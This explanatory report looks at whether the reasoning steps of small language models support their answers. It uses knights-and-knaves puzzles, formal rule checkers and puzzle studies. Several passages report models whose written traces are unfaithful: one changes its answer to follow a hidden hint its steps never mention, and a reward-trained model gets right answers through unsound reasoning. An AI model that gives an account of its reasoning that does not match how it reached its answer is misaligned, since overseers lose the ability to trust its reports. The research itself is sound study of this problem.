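# Reasoning steps that do not support the answer in small language models

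## What reasoning steps are and when they support an answer

A language model is a computer program that continues text. When a question takes some working out, a current model usually writes intermediate steps before its answer. These steps often lead to the answer, but a model can also write orderly, relevant and fluent steps and then give an answthat no reader could have got from them. This happens in models of all sizes. Small models are the easiest to study because training them from scratch and examining their internal workings takes less computing power.

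### How a model comes to write steps

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one of the likelier tokens and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The model produces both the reasoning steps and the final answer this way, and nothing in the process checks the answer against the steps. The steps can influence the answer because they are part of the text the model reads when it produces the answer. But the model also reads the question, and if it has learned a strong link between a question and an answer, it can produce that answer regardless of the steps.

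The computation uses a fixed set of numbers, the model's parameters, which training adjusts. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 came in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. According to *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025), small and large models share an architecture, but the small ones mostly have fewer and narrower layers.

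There is no agreed size limit for a "small" language model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) counts a model as small if it runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 included most models below 10 billion parameters. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) sets the limit at 7 billion, and *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) sets it at 12 billion. This report uses a limit of roughly 10 billion as a reasonable middle.

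Having models write out steps began as a prompting technique. Before 2022, people usually gave a model a new task by putting a few example questions with their answers into the prompt, followed by the new question. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put worked steps between each example question and its answer. In their best-known example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the prompt shows the working (2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11) before the answer. They called such a series of steps a chain of thought. The term now also covers the general practice of having a model write steps before it answers, and the text of the steps is called the reasoning trace.

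On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, the effect depended heavily on size:

| Model | Parameters | Correct without steps (%) | Correct with steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

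The small models did write steps, which Wei and colleagues described as "fluent but illogical chains of thought", and the text often never reached an answer. Writing steps made most models under 10 billion parameters worse, although the 8-billion-parameter PaLM gained a little on three easier sets of word problems.

Two control experiments on the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA suggest why steps helped the big models. In one, the prompt led the model to write a row of dots instead of steps, which gave it extra tokens to compute with but no content. In the other, the model wrote the steps after the answer. It scored 6.4% and 6.1% respectively, about the same as without steps. So both the content of the steps and their position before the answer mattered for this model.

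There is a theoretical reason to expect this. One run of the model passes through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) defines reasoning as a search in which the results of earlier steps determine both the next step and when to stop, and a fixed stack of layers is badly suited to that. Written steps can get around this limit because the model records a partial result and the next run starts from it. The paper reports that, in an idealised setting, a model allowed to write *t* tokens can carry out any computation of *t* steps. This result does not establish whether the steps a model writes in a given case contribute to its answer.

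The 2022 scores are out of date. Those small models had eight examples to imitate and no training in writing reasoning steps, whereas developers now train models to do it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested several models, including Qwen models with 8 billion and 9 billion parameters whose reasoning can be switched on or off. The old description still fits some of what small models write, but identifying which parts requires a case where the right answer is indisputable.

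### A puzzle with one solution

On an island, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Islander A says, "B is a knave." Islander B says, "A and I are of the same kind." Is each one a knight or a knave?

Suppose A is a knave. Then A's statement is false, so B is a knight. B's statement that A and B are of the same kind must then be true, which contradicts A being a knave and B a knight. A is therefore a knight, and A's statement is true, so B is a knave. This is consistent with B's statement, which is false because A and B are of different kinds.

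With two islanders there are only four possibilities, and a reader can also go through them all:

| A | B | "B is a knave" | "A and I are of the same kind" | Fits the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knight | knight | false | true | no, A is a knight and lies |
| knight | knave | true | false | yes |
| knave | knight | false | false | no, B is a knight and lies |
| knave | knave | true | true | no, both are knaves and tell the truth |

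The logician Raymond Smullyan named these puzzles in 1978, and they have become a common test for language models. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) uses two-person puzzles very close to this one, and *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) describes a set with up to eight characters. The puzzles are useful as tests because their rules determine what is true, so a program can check the steps as well as the answer.

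### Four traces for the same puzzle

Here are four traces that a model might write. The first is a sound trace:

> Suppose A is a knave. Then A's statement is false, so B is a knight. Then B's statement is true, so A and B are of the same kind. That is a contradiction, so A is a knight. A's statement is true, so B is a knave. Answer: A is a knight and B is a knave.

The next one could be called idle. Every remark in it is true:

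> Every islander is a knight or a knave. Knights tell the truth and knaves lie. A's statement is about B, and B's statement is about both of them. The answer has to fit both statements. Answer: A is a knight and B is a knave.

In a contradicted trace, the steps lead to one answer and the model gives the opposite:

> If B is a knight, B's statement is true, so A is a knight too. If B is a knave, B's statement is false, so A is of the other kind, which again makes A a knight. So A is a knight, A's statement is true, and B is a knave. Answer: A is a knave and B is a knight.

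And a flawed trace contains a false step but ends in the right place:

> A knight would never say that he is of the same kind as someone else. B says this, so B is a knave. A says that B is a knave, which is true, so A is a knight. Answer: A is a knight and B is a knave.

The flawed trace opens with a false claim, because a knight can truthfully say that he and another knight are of the same kind. B is a knave, but not for the reason the trace gives.

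### Validity and support

Nwadike and colleagues call a trace valid when its steps are "locally correct", meaning that each is right under the rules of the problem, and "globally consistent", meaning that they agree with each other and with the conclusion. The flawed trace fails local correctness at its first sentence. The contradicted trace is locally correct throughout but fails global consistency at the end.

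The idle trace passes both. None of its remarks is false or conflicts with the answer, but a reader who had only those remarks would still have to solve the puzzle. Many true sentences are consistent with an answer without giving a reason to believe it. Support is therefore a further property. A trace supports an answer if a reader could get from its steps to that answer without solving the problem from scratch.

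By this definition, the sound and flawed traces support their answers, while the idle and contradicted traces do not. A reader who accepts the flawed trace's steps arrives at "A is a knight and B is a knave"; the only problem is that the reader should not accept the first step. Validity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for support.

Nwadike and colleagues propose two measures for scoring traces. Give each of the *T* steps in a trace a value *v* of 1 if it passes a check and 0 if it fails. The step validity rate is the average of these values, (*v*₁ + … + *v*_T)/*T*. The verified solution rate is their product, *v*₁ × … × *v*_T, which is 0 if any step fails. Both are then averaged over all the problems in a test. If the three sentences of the flawed trace count as three steps and only the first fails, the trace scores 2/3 and 0. The idle trace scores 1 and 1, the same as the sound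 one. So does the contradicted trace, unless the checker treats the final answer as one more step. A test that counts correct steps can thus give a perfect score to a trace whose steps do not support the answer. It is therefore convenient to call a trace valid when every step is correct, and to treat whether the steps support the answer as a separate question.

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides the subject differently, sorting the criteria in the literature into four: whether a step is true to the question (groundedness), whether it contains an error (validity), whether earlier steps supply what it needs (coherence), and whether it helps to reach the right answer (utility). An answer that no earlier step leads to would fail on coherence in this scheme. In the talk *A systematic analysis of chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs*, He He (2022) gives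 an example of a step that is valid but lacks utility. The task is to show that Fae, a carnivore, is not herbivorous. "Carnivores are not herbivorous" advances the proof. "Every carnivore is a mammal" is also true in her example but leads away from the goal. All the steps in the idle trace lack utility, because none of them brings the goal closer.

A right answer also does not show that the steps are valid. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark in which invalid traces with right answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level mathematics problems.

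### Causal use and faithfulness

Anyone with the puzzle and the trace can judge whether the steps are valid and whether they support the answer, without access to the model. But neither judgement shows whether or how the model used the steps. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) similarly distinguishes dependence observed in a model's behaviour from dependence that a reader infers from the meaning of the text.

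Causal use is the degree to which the answer changes when someone alters or removes the steps. To test it, someone can change "so A is a knight" to "so A is a knave" in the sound trace, delete everything after that step, and let the model finish. If the model now answers that A is a knave, it was using that step. If it still gives the right answer, it probably got the answer another way. It may have seen the puzzle in training or worked out the answer directly from the question. It may also have corrected the planted error, so the results need careful interpretation. A trace can therefore be sound even when the model would have given the same answer without it.

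Small models can use the steps they state. Bhupatiraju (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. He replaced the model's internal activations at the place where it states a step with activations from a run with different facts, then checked whether the answer changed to the value he had predicted. It did for 76.9% of the steps, compared with 11.3% when he made the swap at a random position. Qwen3-4B used its steps far more than the small models of 2022 did, though its answers did not depend on a fair number of them.

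Faithfulness is the degree to which the trace describes the computation that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the standard example, in which someone adds a misleading hint to the prompt. The model changes its answer to match the hint, but the steps stay nearly the same and never mention it. The trace therefore omits what changed the answer. The steps also fail to support the new answer, at least when they are specific enough to favor a particular answer, because the same steps can hardly lead to both the old answer and the new one.

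Causal use and faithfulness are different properties, although Nwadike and colleagues come close to treating them as one. They call a trace faithful when it reflects the information that the model relied on, and they test this by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. But suppose a hint in the prompt biases the steps towards one answer, and the model then follows its steps. The answer depends on the steps, so there is causal use, but the trace is unfaithful because it omits the hint's influence. A model might also solve the knights-and-knaves puzzle internally and then write an accurate account of how it did so. Editing that account may not change the answer, because the model can solve the puzzle again, so the trace would be faithful even though the model didn't use it.

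Faithfulness and validity are independent as well. A model could actually be using the false rule that knights never claim to be of the same kind as anyone, in which case the flawed trace accurately records bad reasoning. Conversely, *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) counts 605 faithful and 185 unfaithful traces among those that ended in right answers, so nearly a quarter of the right answers came with an account that did not match how the model reached them.

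Lee and Hockenmaier point out that "faithfulness" in the literature on reasoning steps most often means logical consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is closer to validity. Only some papers use it to mean a true description of the model's internal process.

### What a score for right answers leaves out

Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of right answers. Setting the answer against the support for it gives four cells. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, use this division, and the puzzle supplies an example for each:

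| | The trace supports the answer | The trace does not support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | the sound trace; the flawed trace | the idle trace |
| Wrong answer | an honest mistake | the contradicted trace |

Accuracy separates right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't measure whether the steps support the answer. This is a bigger problem for right answers, because one whose steps don't support it scores the same as one with a proof. Wei and colleagues found such a case when they read 50 traces behind right answers from the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA. In the problem, a third of 36 penguins go swimming and another third go into a cave. The model worked out that each group has 12 penguins and never subtracted either from 36, but gave 12 as the number left, which happens to be right. Such luck was rare (the main text counts two cases in the 50, the appendix one), but the answers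 to these problems could be any number. Wei and colleagues expected much more of it in multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. A blind guess at the knights-and-knaves puzzle is right one time in four.

To measure support, Ovalle and colleagues cut the final answer off each trace and asked a judge, human or machine, which of the multiple-choice options the remaining steps pointed to. The judge could also call the steps inconclusive. Their questions were mostly about history and government, and their models were all well above the small range. For Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion model, their published rates imply the following division of all its responses:

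| | English (%) | Korean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, supported | 85.8 | 70.2 |
| Right answer, unsupported | 1.3 | 6.8 |
| Wrong answer, supported | 11.2 | 16.5 |
| Wrong answer, unsupported | 1.7 | 6.5 |

In English, both kinds of unsupported answer were uncommon, and they made up a much larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. The Korean figures are several times higher, but the judge read those traces in machine translation, which may explain some of the gap. Figures of 1 or 2% deserve little weight in any case. The machine judge agreed with the human annotators on only 62.5% of the 24 traces where the two could be compared, and errors at about that rate could easily produce or hide such small figures.

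The bottom row of the four-cell table also matters, because it separates wrong answers that follow from their steps from wrong answers that don't. Suppose a model misreads B's statement as "A and I are of different kinds". If B is a knight, the statement is true and A is a knave. If B is a knave, the statement is false, so the two are of the same kind and A is again a knave. A's statement is therefore false, and B is a knight. This is an honest mistake, meaning that the answer is wrong but follows from the steps. Wei and colleagues give a real example from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, which was asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire. It multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, but the right answer is 8. A teacher can find the faulty step in a mistake like this and correct it. With disconnected steps, which look like reasoning but do not support the answer given, there may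 be no faulty step to find. *TrAC* (2026) gives an invented algebra example in which the model answers 8 even though its last step, *x* − 2 = 8, is correct and gives *x* = 10.

Judging whether steps support an answer takes care, because a capable reader tends to repair an argument while following it. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) addresses this problem in a study of students' errors in mathematics. It gives a model a flawed trace with the answer hidden and instructs it to continue the student's logic without correcting it. If the model reaches the student's wrong answer, the trace supports that answer. The study separately counts cases in which the model corrects the mistake and reaches the right answer.

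The share of wrong answers that come from slips in genuine reasoning varies with the task, and in at least one task it is a minority. Dai and Fan asked models of many sizes to count long rows of identical items and read all 697 traces in their sample that ended in a wrong answer. In 434, the answer could not be derived from the visible steps. Some of these traces described a method without applying it, some broke off, and some confirmed a number that the model had named before it began to count. Another 151 contained slips in a genuine count, such as a last group of the wrong size. The proportion of answers that cannot be derived from the visible steps may well be lower elsewhere, because identical items are unusually hard to count in writing, where nothing marks which item one has reached, and because some of the providers show only a summary of the steps.

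## How a puzzle's rules are used to check reasoning steps

Dai and Fan had to read their traces one at a time. When a task's rules are fully stated, a program called a rule checker can do most of that work. It replays a trace, reports the first illegal step, and compares what the steps imply with the answer given. The difficult part is deciding which facts the checker may use to derive the answer. In a puzzle with one solution, the clues alone imply the right answer, so a checker that may use all the clues can approve steps that contribute nothing.

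### From sentences to formulas

The program splits the trace into single claims and translates each one into a formula. It tests each formula against the rules and the earlier claims. Then it works out which answers the claims allow and checks whether the model's answer is the only one.

For the knights-and-knaves puzzle the translation is short. Let *a* mean "A is a knight" and *b* mean "B is a knight". A knight's statement is true and a knave's is false, so each clue becomes an equivalence:

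- A says "B is a knave": *a* is true exactly when *b* is false.
- B says "A and I are of the same kind": *b* is true exactly when *a* and *b* have the same value.

The second clue holds exactly when *a* is true, whatever the value of *b*, so B's statement alone is enough to show that A is a knight.

Many studies test steps with Z3, a program that determines whether any assignment of values makes all the formulas in a set true. To test whether a claim follows from some facts, the checker adds the claim's negation to them. If no assignment makes all of these formulas true, the claim follows. *LogicTrack* (2026) describes a system that runs this test on each step as the model produces it and adds every verified conclusion to the facts available for the next step.

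The sound trace contains the words "B is a knight", which is false in this puzzle but correct under the supposition that A is a knave. The checker has to record this claim as "if A is a knave, B is a knight", or it will wrongly report an error.

### The four traces, claim by claim

The table shows which of the four possible assignments each claim rules out, based only on the claims and the rule that everyone is a knight or a knave. Each assignment lists A's role first.

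| Trace | Claim | Newly ruled out | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | If A is a knave, B is a knight | knave–knave | 3 |
| | If A is a knave, both are of the same kind | knave–knight | 2 |
| | A is a knight | nothing | 2 |
| | B is a knave | knight–knight | 1 |
| Idle | All four remarks | nothing | 4 |
| Contradicted | If B is a knight, A is a knight | knave–knight | 3 |
| | If B is a knave, A is a knight | knave–knave | 2 |
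| | A is a knight | nothing | 2 |
| | B is a knave | knight–knight | 1 |
| Flawed | A knight never says he is of someone else's kind | illegal step | 4 |
| | B is a knave | knight–knight, knave–knight | 2 |
| | A is a knight | knave–knave | 1 |

The sound, contradicted and flawed traces all end with knight–knave as the only assignment left. The contradicted trace then answers knave–knight, which its first claim had ruled out. The idle trace leaves every assignment possible.

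The result of the check depends heavily on how remarks are translated. For example, the idle remark "The answer has to fit both statements" contains no inference from the statements. But a generous translator could write it as the two clues joined together, which rules out three assignments. The idle trace would then appear to prove its answer.

### Why following from the clues is not enough

Checking whether the answer follows from the clues and the steps together cannot show whether the steps support a right answer. The clues of a puzzle with one solution already imply that solution, and adding premises to a valid argument never makes it invalid. The right answer therefore follows from the clues plus any steps, including those in the idle trace.

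Checking a single step against the clues can also miss bad reasoning. Every true statement about who is a knight follows from the clues, so "B is a knave" passes in the flawed trace even though the reason given for it is false. When a step starts from a false supposition, even a wrong conclusion can pass. The clues refute "A is a knave", and anything follows from a contradiction, so a solver that has both clues will accept "if A is a knave, B is a knave" as well as the correct "if A is a knave, B is a knight". *Rewarding Novel Deductions* excludes such cases by using a definition of implication that requires that the premises and the conclusion can be true together. But if this requirement were applied with all the clues to a proof by contradiction, it would also exclude the correct steps.

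One remedy is for the checker to remove the clues, which are what A and B said, keep the general rules of the island, and test whether the steps and rules together imply the answer. The steps support the answer if only one assignment is left and it is the answer given. The last column of the table shows the results. The sound and flawed traces pass and the other two fail, which matches the definition of support. The checker must also discard any step that merely restates a clue, because keeping it would reintroduce the clue.

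*Rewarding Novel Deductions* withholds the clues in two of its tests. The first counts a valid step as novel if it neither restates a clue nor already follows from the earlier steps and the general rules. "A is a knight" in the sound trace is not novel, although a reader would probably call it the most important line of the proof, because the two conditional claims before it had already ruled out both assignments in which A is a knave. The second test checks only that the steps and the final answer can all be true together. The idle trace passes because its remarks rule nothing out and are therefore compatible with any answer.

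The other remedy is to leave the clues in but allow only a short inference in each step. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediates* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) requires a model to list fewer than five premises for each step, and a prover tests whether the conclusion follows from them. The last step must reach the statement in question. This limit is too loose for the two-islander puzzle, which has only two clues, because the idle trace could cite both and pass. A limit of one clue per step works better here. Each clue alone leaves two assignments open, so the idle trace cannot reach its answer in one step. The flawed trace also fails, because B's statement alone does not prove that B is a knave.

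| Test | Sound | Idle | Contradicted | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clues and steps together imply the answer | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Steps are compatible with the answer, clues withheld | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Steps imply the answer, clues withheld | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Every step and the answer follow from earlier steps and at most one clue | pass | fail | fail | fail |

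The last two tests differ on the flawed trace because the short-inference rule, applied to every step, tests validity as well as support. They also differ on a trace that stops slightly early. Suppose a model proves that A is a knight and then gives the full answer without mentioning B. With the clues withheld, two assignments remain possible, so the trace fails. Most readers would see from A's statement that B must be a knave and regard the answer as supported. For such traces, applying the short-inference rule to the final step alone is closer to what a reader does, although someone has to set the maximum length of a short inference.

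### Guessing

A right answer is better evidence when it is hard to guess. A blind guess about whether a set of conditions can be satisfied is right half the time. A puzzle with *n* islanders has 2ⁿ possible assignments, so the chance of a lucky guess falls from 1 in 4 with two islanders to 1 in 256 with eight. The number of possibilities grows faster in zebra puzzles, in which one matches people, pets, drinks and so on to a row of houses. Three houses and three categories allow 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 arrangements, and six houses with six categories allow about 1.4 × 10¹⁷.

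If a model works out half of its puzzles and guesses the rest at random, a third of its right answers are lucky when each puzzle has two possible answers. Only 0.4% are lucky when each puzzle has eight islanders, which allows 256 possible answers. More possible answers also make it less likely that the steps and the answer match by coincidence. Models seldom guess blindly, though. A model that has correctly identified six of the eight islanders has a one in four chance of getting the other two right.

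Correct answers do not show that the reasoning steps are sound, even when luck is ruled out. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on knights-and-knaves puzzles and rewarded it only for the format and the right answer. It then answered 94.25% of puzzles with eight islanders correctly, but a larger language model used as a judge found both a right answer and sound reasoning in only 47.94% of cases. Guessing cannot explain the difference, since a random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right. Either the model often reached the answer in a way that its written reasoning does not show, or the judge was too strict.

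### Proofs that a program can read back

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, avoided most of the translation problem by starting from logic. To produce the PrOntoQA data set, their program creates a small chain of categories, such as "every cat is a carnivore", and a proof that follows the chain, then uses a simple grammar to write both in English. Running the grammar in reverse turns a model's sentences back into formulas, and any sentence that does not fit the grammar counts as an error. Most of the problems use invented names such as "wumpus", so that a model cannot answer using facts about real animals from its training data.

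The program checks each step for three properties. A step is valid if it follows from what came before, atomic if it takes exactly one deduction, and misleading if it is valid but leaves the path to the goal. The proof counts as correct if an unbroken path of acceptable steps runs from the premises to the conclusion. Under the strict score, which is an early form of the short-inference rule, every step on the path must be a single deduction. A looser score allows the model to skip steps. Invalid steps off the path don't affect either score.

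The proofs are worth checking because each question has only two possible answers, true or false. Across 48 experiments of 400 problems each, the share of right answers correlated poorly with the strict proof score but well with the most permissive one. Saparov and He concluded that answer accuracy is a reasonable measure of reasoning ability on this task. That may hold for comparing whole experiments, but it does not show that any particular right answer was supported by a proof.

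The best model tested was OpenAI's text-davinci-002. On five-step problems with invented names, 93.2% of its steps were valid by the one deduction rule the task needs. Its failed proofs most often first went wrong at a valid but misleading step, after which the model did not return to the correct proof. The smaller models, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and their first error was more often an invalid or skipped step.

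### Graphs of claims

Current models write much longer traces, full of restatements, abandoned attempts and double-checking. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) turns such traces into graphs in which each node is a claim and each arrow runs from a premise to a conclusion. Its main example is Tents, a grid puzzle in which the player places a tent beside every tree, keeps the tents from touching, and matches the number of tents given for each row and column.

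Building a graph takes three stages. First, pattern matching and a language model extract the claims. A second language model looks for a rule that derives each claim from earlier ones, and if it finds none, the graph records the claim as stated rather than derived. A program that runs the puzzle then checks the claims against the clues and the solution.

The graph yields several measures. The solution-supporting share is the proportion of claims that belong to the solution or lead to it along the arrows. Verification overhead compares the amount of checking after the solution with the amount of reasoning that led to it. First-error depth is how far along the chain of deductions the first false claim appears.

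The main measure is efficiency, η. Imagine a marker that starts on a random claim among those with no incoming arrow and follows arrows at random until it reaches a claim with none leading out. The expected visits to each claim, scaled to add up to 1, form a probability distribution with entropy *H*, which is high when the visits spread evenly over many claims. With |*V*| claims in the graph and |*C*\*| claims needed to write down the solution,

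η = (log |*V*| − *H*) / (log |*V*| − log |*C*\*|).

In a graph of 16 claims where the solution needs 4, η is 0 if the visits are spread evenly over all 16 claims, 0.5 if they are spread evenly over 8, and 1 if they are spread evenly over 4. The formula uses only the number of claims in the solution, not which claims they are, so a trace whose visits were spread evenly over four irrelevant claims would also score 1. The solution-supporting share is therefore a better measure of support.

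In 85 solved Tents traces from three large models, efficiency was almost uncorrelated with length (*r* = −0.05) but moderately correlated with the solution-supporting share (*r* = 0.55). Longer traces tended to have more verification overhead (*r* = 0.53). Berdoz and colleagues also compared 10 failed traces with 35 solved ones from puzzles of the same sizes. The failed traces averaged 256 claims, of which 78% were correct, while the solved traces averaged 168, of which 90% were correct. Even in the solved traces, only 43% of the claims contributed to the solution. These models have hundreds of billions of parameters, so the figures are weak evidence about small models, but the method would work on any trace with enough explicit reasoning.

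The program compares each tent placement with the known solution rather than checking whether earlier steps entail it, so it marks a lucky guess correct just as it does a deduction. Only the arrows in the graph distinguish the two, and they are the less reliable part of the graph. When Berdoz and colleagues inspected 200 deductions by hand, 151 (75.5%) were fully correct. Most of the errors were missing premises, which are less serious than invented connections. The program also does not track the model's partial solutions, so it does not check claims about the state of the board partway through, such as "row 3 already has its tent".

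### Checking while the model writes

A checker can also intervene before the trace is finished. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) pauses at regular points in the text to start a second copy of the run. It prompts this copy to write out the current state of the solution, such as which pet is in which house, while the original run continues. Z3 then tests that state against the clues. If Z3 finds a contradiction, the system deletes everything written since the copy was made, adds a message about the error, and lets the model continue from there. After five failed corrections, the system returns no solution.

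On the largest zebra puzzles, using the rules to check reasoning steps raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B from 79.2% to 92.2% with only 3% more tokens. The much smaller gemma-4-E4B rose from 23.4% to 29.2%, and to 50.5% when the system allowed up to four attempts, which took three times the original number of tokens. Extracting the state seems to be the easy part, at least in mazes, where about 12,000 extractions produced 5 wrong states and missed 15.

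These gains are weak evidence about the models' own reasoning. In a puzzle with one solution, a partial assignment is compatible with the clues only if every entry in it is right. A solver that tests compatibility therefore works like an answer key, and each error message shows the model that at least one of its entries is wrong. The test also doesn't check how the model arrived at an entry, so a correct guess passes. The method can stop a model from building on a false step, but it would not flag anything in the idle trace.

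### Solvers and language models as judges

A solver reliably works out what follows from its formulas, and most of its mistakes come from formulas that mistranslate the text. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes translations that fail to run from translations that run but encode the wrong meaning. The second kind is more dangerous because it produces no error message.

For example, a translator might turn B's "A and I are of the same kind" into "A and I are both knights". The puzzle still has exactly one solution, in which A is a knight and B is a knave, so checking the number of solutions would not reveal the error. But the contradicted trace correctly reasons from B's original statement that if B is a knave, then A is a knight. This does not follow from the mistranslated statement, so a checker that tests each step against the clue it cites would wrongly reject the step. *Rewarding Novel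 Deductions* is vulnerable to this kind of error because the model under test writes the formal clues and the program confirms only that they yield a single answer.

*FOL-Proof* (2026) guards against translation errors by producing a second translation from a grammatical analysis of the sentence, without a language model, and using Z3 to test whether the two translations are equivalent. Without a check like this, the guarantee covers only the formulas, not whether they match the original sentences. *VeriCoT* (2025) acknowledges this limit for its own checker, which also relies on a language model to supply unstated premises, some of which may be false.

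Checkers differ in how strictly they treat skipped steps. The checker in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) treats any small leap or unstated assumption as a failure. It would probably reject "A is a knight, so B is a knave" unless the trace also mentioned what A said. A language model acting as judge will usually fill in a gap like that, as a person would, but it can also supply the whole argument for a trace whose steps don't support the answer.

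Solvers are better at checking steps when a model takes an unexpected route, because they accept any step that follows logically. A judge that works from a reference solution may reject a valid step that differs from it. The prompt in *SATBench* (2025) includes one reason why the conditions conflict and an instruction to check for agreement with it, so a trace based on a different conflict could fail. Checkers with a fixed list of deduction rules have a similar weakness. In a claim graph, a deduction by an unlisted rule would look like an unsupported assertion.

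Chen and colleagues used a judge to measure soundness because a judge reads the whole trace, while the formal statements their prover verifies may not cover everything in the model's prose. Such difficulties largely disappear when the trace contains only moves, such as the steps of a path through a maze, because a program can replay the moves exactly as the model wrote them.

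## What rule-checked puzzles show about existing models

Puzzle studies have scored the answers of models of every size, but most have scored the steps of large models only. One exception is *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), which uses traces made entirely of moves. Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues trained two models that are tiny by current standards, T5-small (60 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million), and recorded how each attempt failed.

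### Legal moves that do not reach the goal

The study uses four puzzles. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of labelled blocks by moving one top block at a time. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checkers Jumping, two groups of checkers have to swap places while moving only forward. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may stay with whom. A 2025 study of large models used the same puzzles, and researchers still dispute what failure on them means.

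The collection contains 10,817 puzzles, each with a shortest solution. Mannem and colleagues trained the models on puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 (the number of blocks, disks, checkers of each color or pairs of people). They tested the models on held-out puzzles of the same sizes and on sizes 8 to 10. At each step, the model receives the current position and the goal and writes the next position, which a program checks. An attempt succeeds if it reaches the goal using only legal moves and at most twice the minimum number.

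The models made real progress only in Blocks World. T5-small solved 97.3% of the held-out puzzles and 81.0% of the larger ones, while GPT-2 solved 24.5% of the held-out puzzles and none of the larger ones. The published percentages imply that GPT-2 failed on 83 of the held-out puzzles. In 67 of these attempts it returned to a position it had already visited, in 10 it wrote something the program could not read, and in 6 it stopped early. It never made an illegal move on these puzzles, so it had learned which moves the rules allow, but it often couldn't choose the ones that lead to the goal. That knowledge of the rules did not carry over to the larger puzzles, where illegal moves caused 91.4% of its failures.

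A score that counts only valid steps would give full marks to the 67 looping attempts. The loops occur partly because the model's input contains only the current position and the goal, with no record of earlier positions. The moves in these attempts are themselves the answer, so "disconnected" doesn't quite describe them. The word fits early stops better. In the training data, a special marker ends each finished solution, so writing it too soon marks a puzzle as solved when the model's own moves show that it isn't.

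On the other three puzzles, both models scored close to zero. Neither solved any River Crossing puzzle, and the only Checkers puzzles they solved started in the goal position. T5-small solved a single Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which needed one move. Mannem and colleagues point out that small error rates compound over a long solution. If each move goes wrong with probability ε, the chance of getting *L* moves right is (1 − ε)^*L*. If ε is 5%, that chance is 60% for 10 moves but only 0.1% for the 127 moves that a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi requires. A model that follows the rules on most moves can therefore still fail a long puzzle.

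This does not explain why T5-small failed with two disks, where a solution takes three moves and the same formula predicts 86% success. Mannem and colleagues suggest that the model cannot represent the recursive method the puzzle needs. A shortage of training examples is at least as plausible, since the collection has only 42 Tower of Hanoi puzzles of the sizes used for training.

### Correct moves for bad reasons

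A correct move can also come with a bad argument. In *Assessing Logical Puzzle Solving in Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and Zhang (2023) had GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-3.5 play Minesweeper, in which the player opens cells in a grid while avoiding hidden mines. Each opened cell shows how many of its neighbors, including diagonal ones, contain mines. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, so the results don't establish anything definite about small models, and all three are now several generations old.

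Li and colleagues first tested two component skills. The better version of GPT-3.5 correctly read the state of a given cell in up to 89.7% of trials, but correctly counted the neighbors of a given kind in only 37.3%. The models then played Minesweeper on 5 × 5 boards with four mines. GPT-3.5 was given 100 boards and GPT-4 was given 10, and no model solved any. A human player solved 89 of the 100.

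Li and colleagues then read the reasoning by hand for the five boards where each model had made the most valid moves, meaning moves that advanced the game without setting off a mine. In the best setting, 95.6% of GPT-3.5's moves in this sample were valid, but they found accurate and coherent logic in none of its 246 traces across all settings. With the board written as a list of coordinates, 84.2% of GPT-4's moves were valid and 26.4% of its 38 traces were coherent.

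Here are the top three rows of one of GPT-3.5's boards, with question marks for unopened cells:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | blank | 1 | ? | ? | ? |
| Row 2 | blank | 1 | 2 | 4 | ? |
| Row 3 | blank | blank | blank | 1 | 1 |

The model wrote that three of the 4's neighbors were open and one, in row 1 and column 4, was not. It gave the total number of mines, four, as the reason why "it is logical to deduce" that this cell holds a mine. It correctly flagged the cell, but the 4 actually has four unopened neighbors, so all four must be mines.

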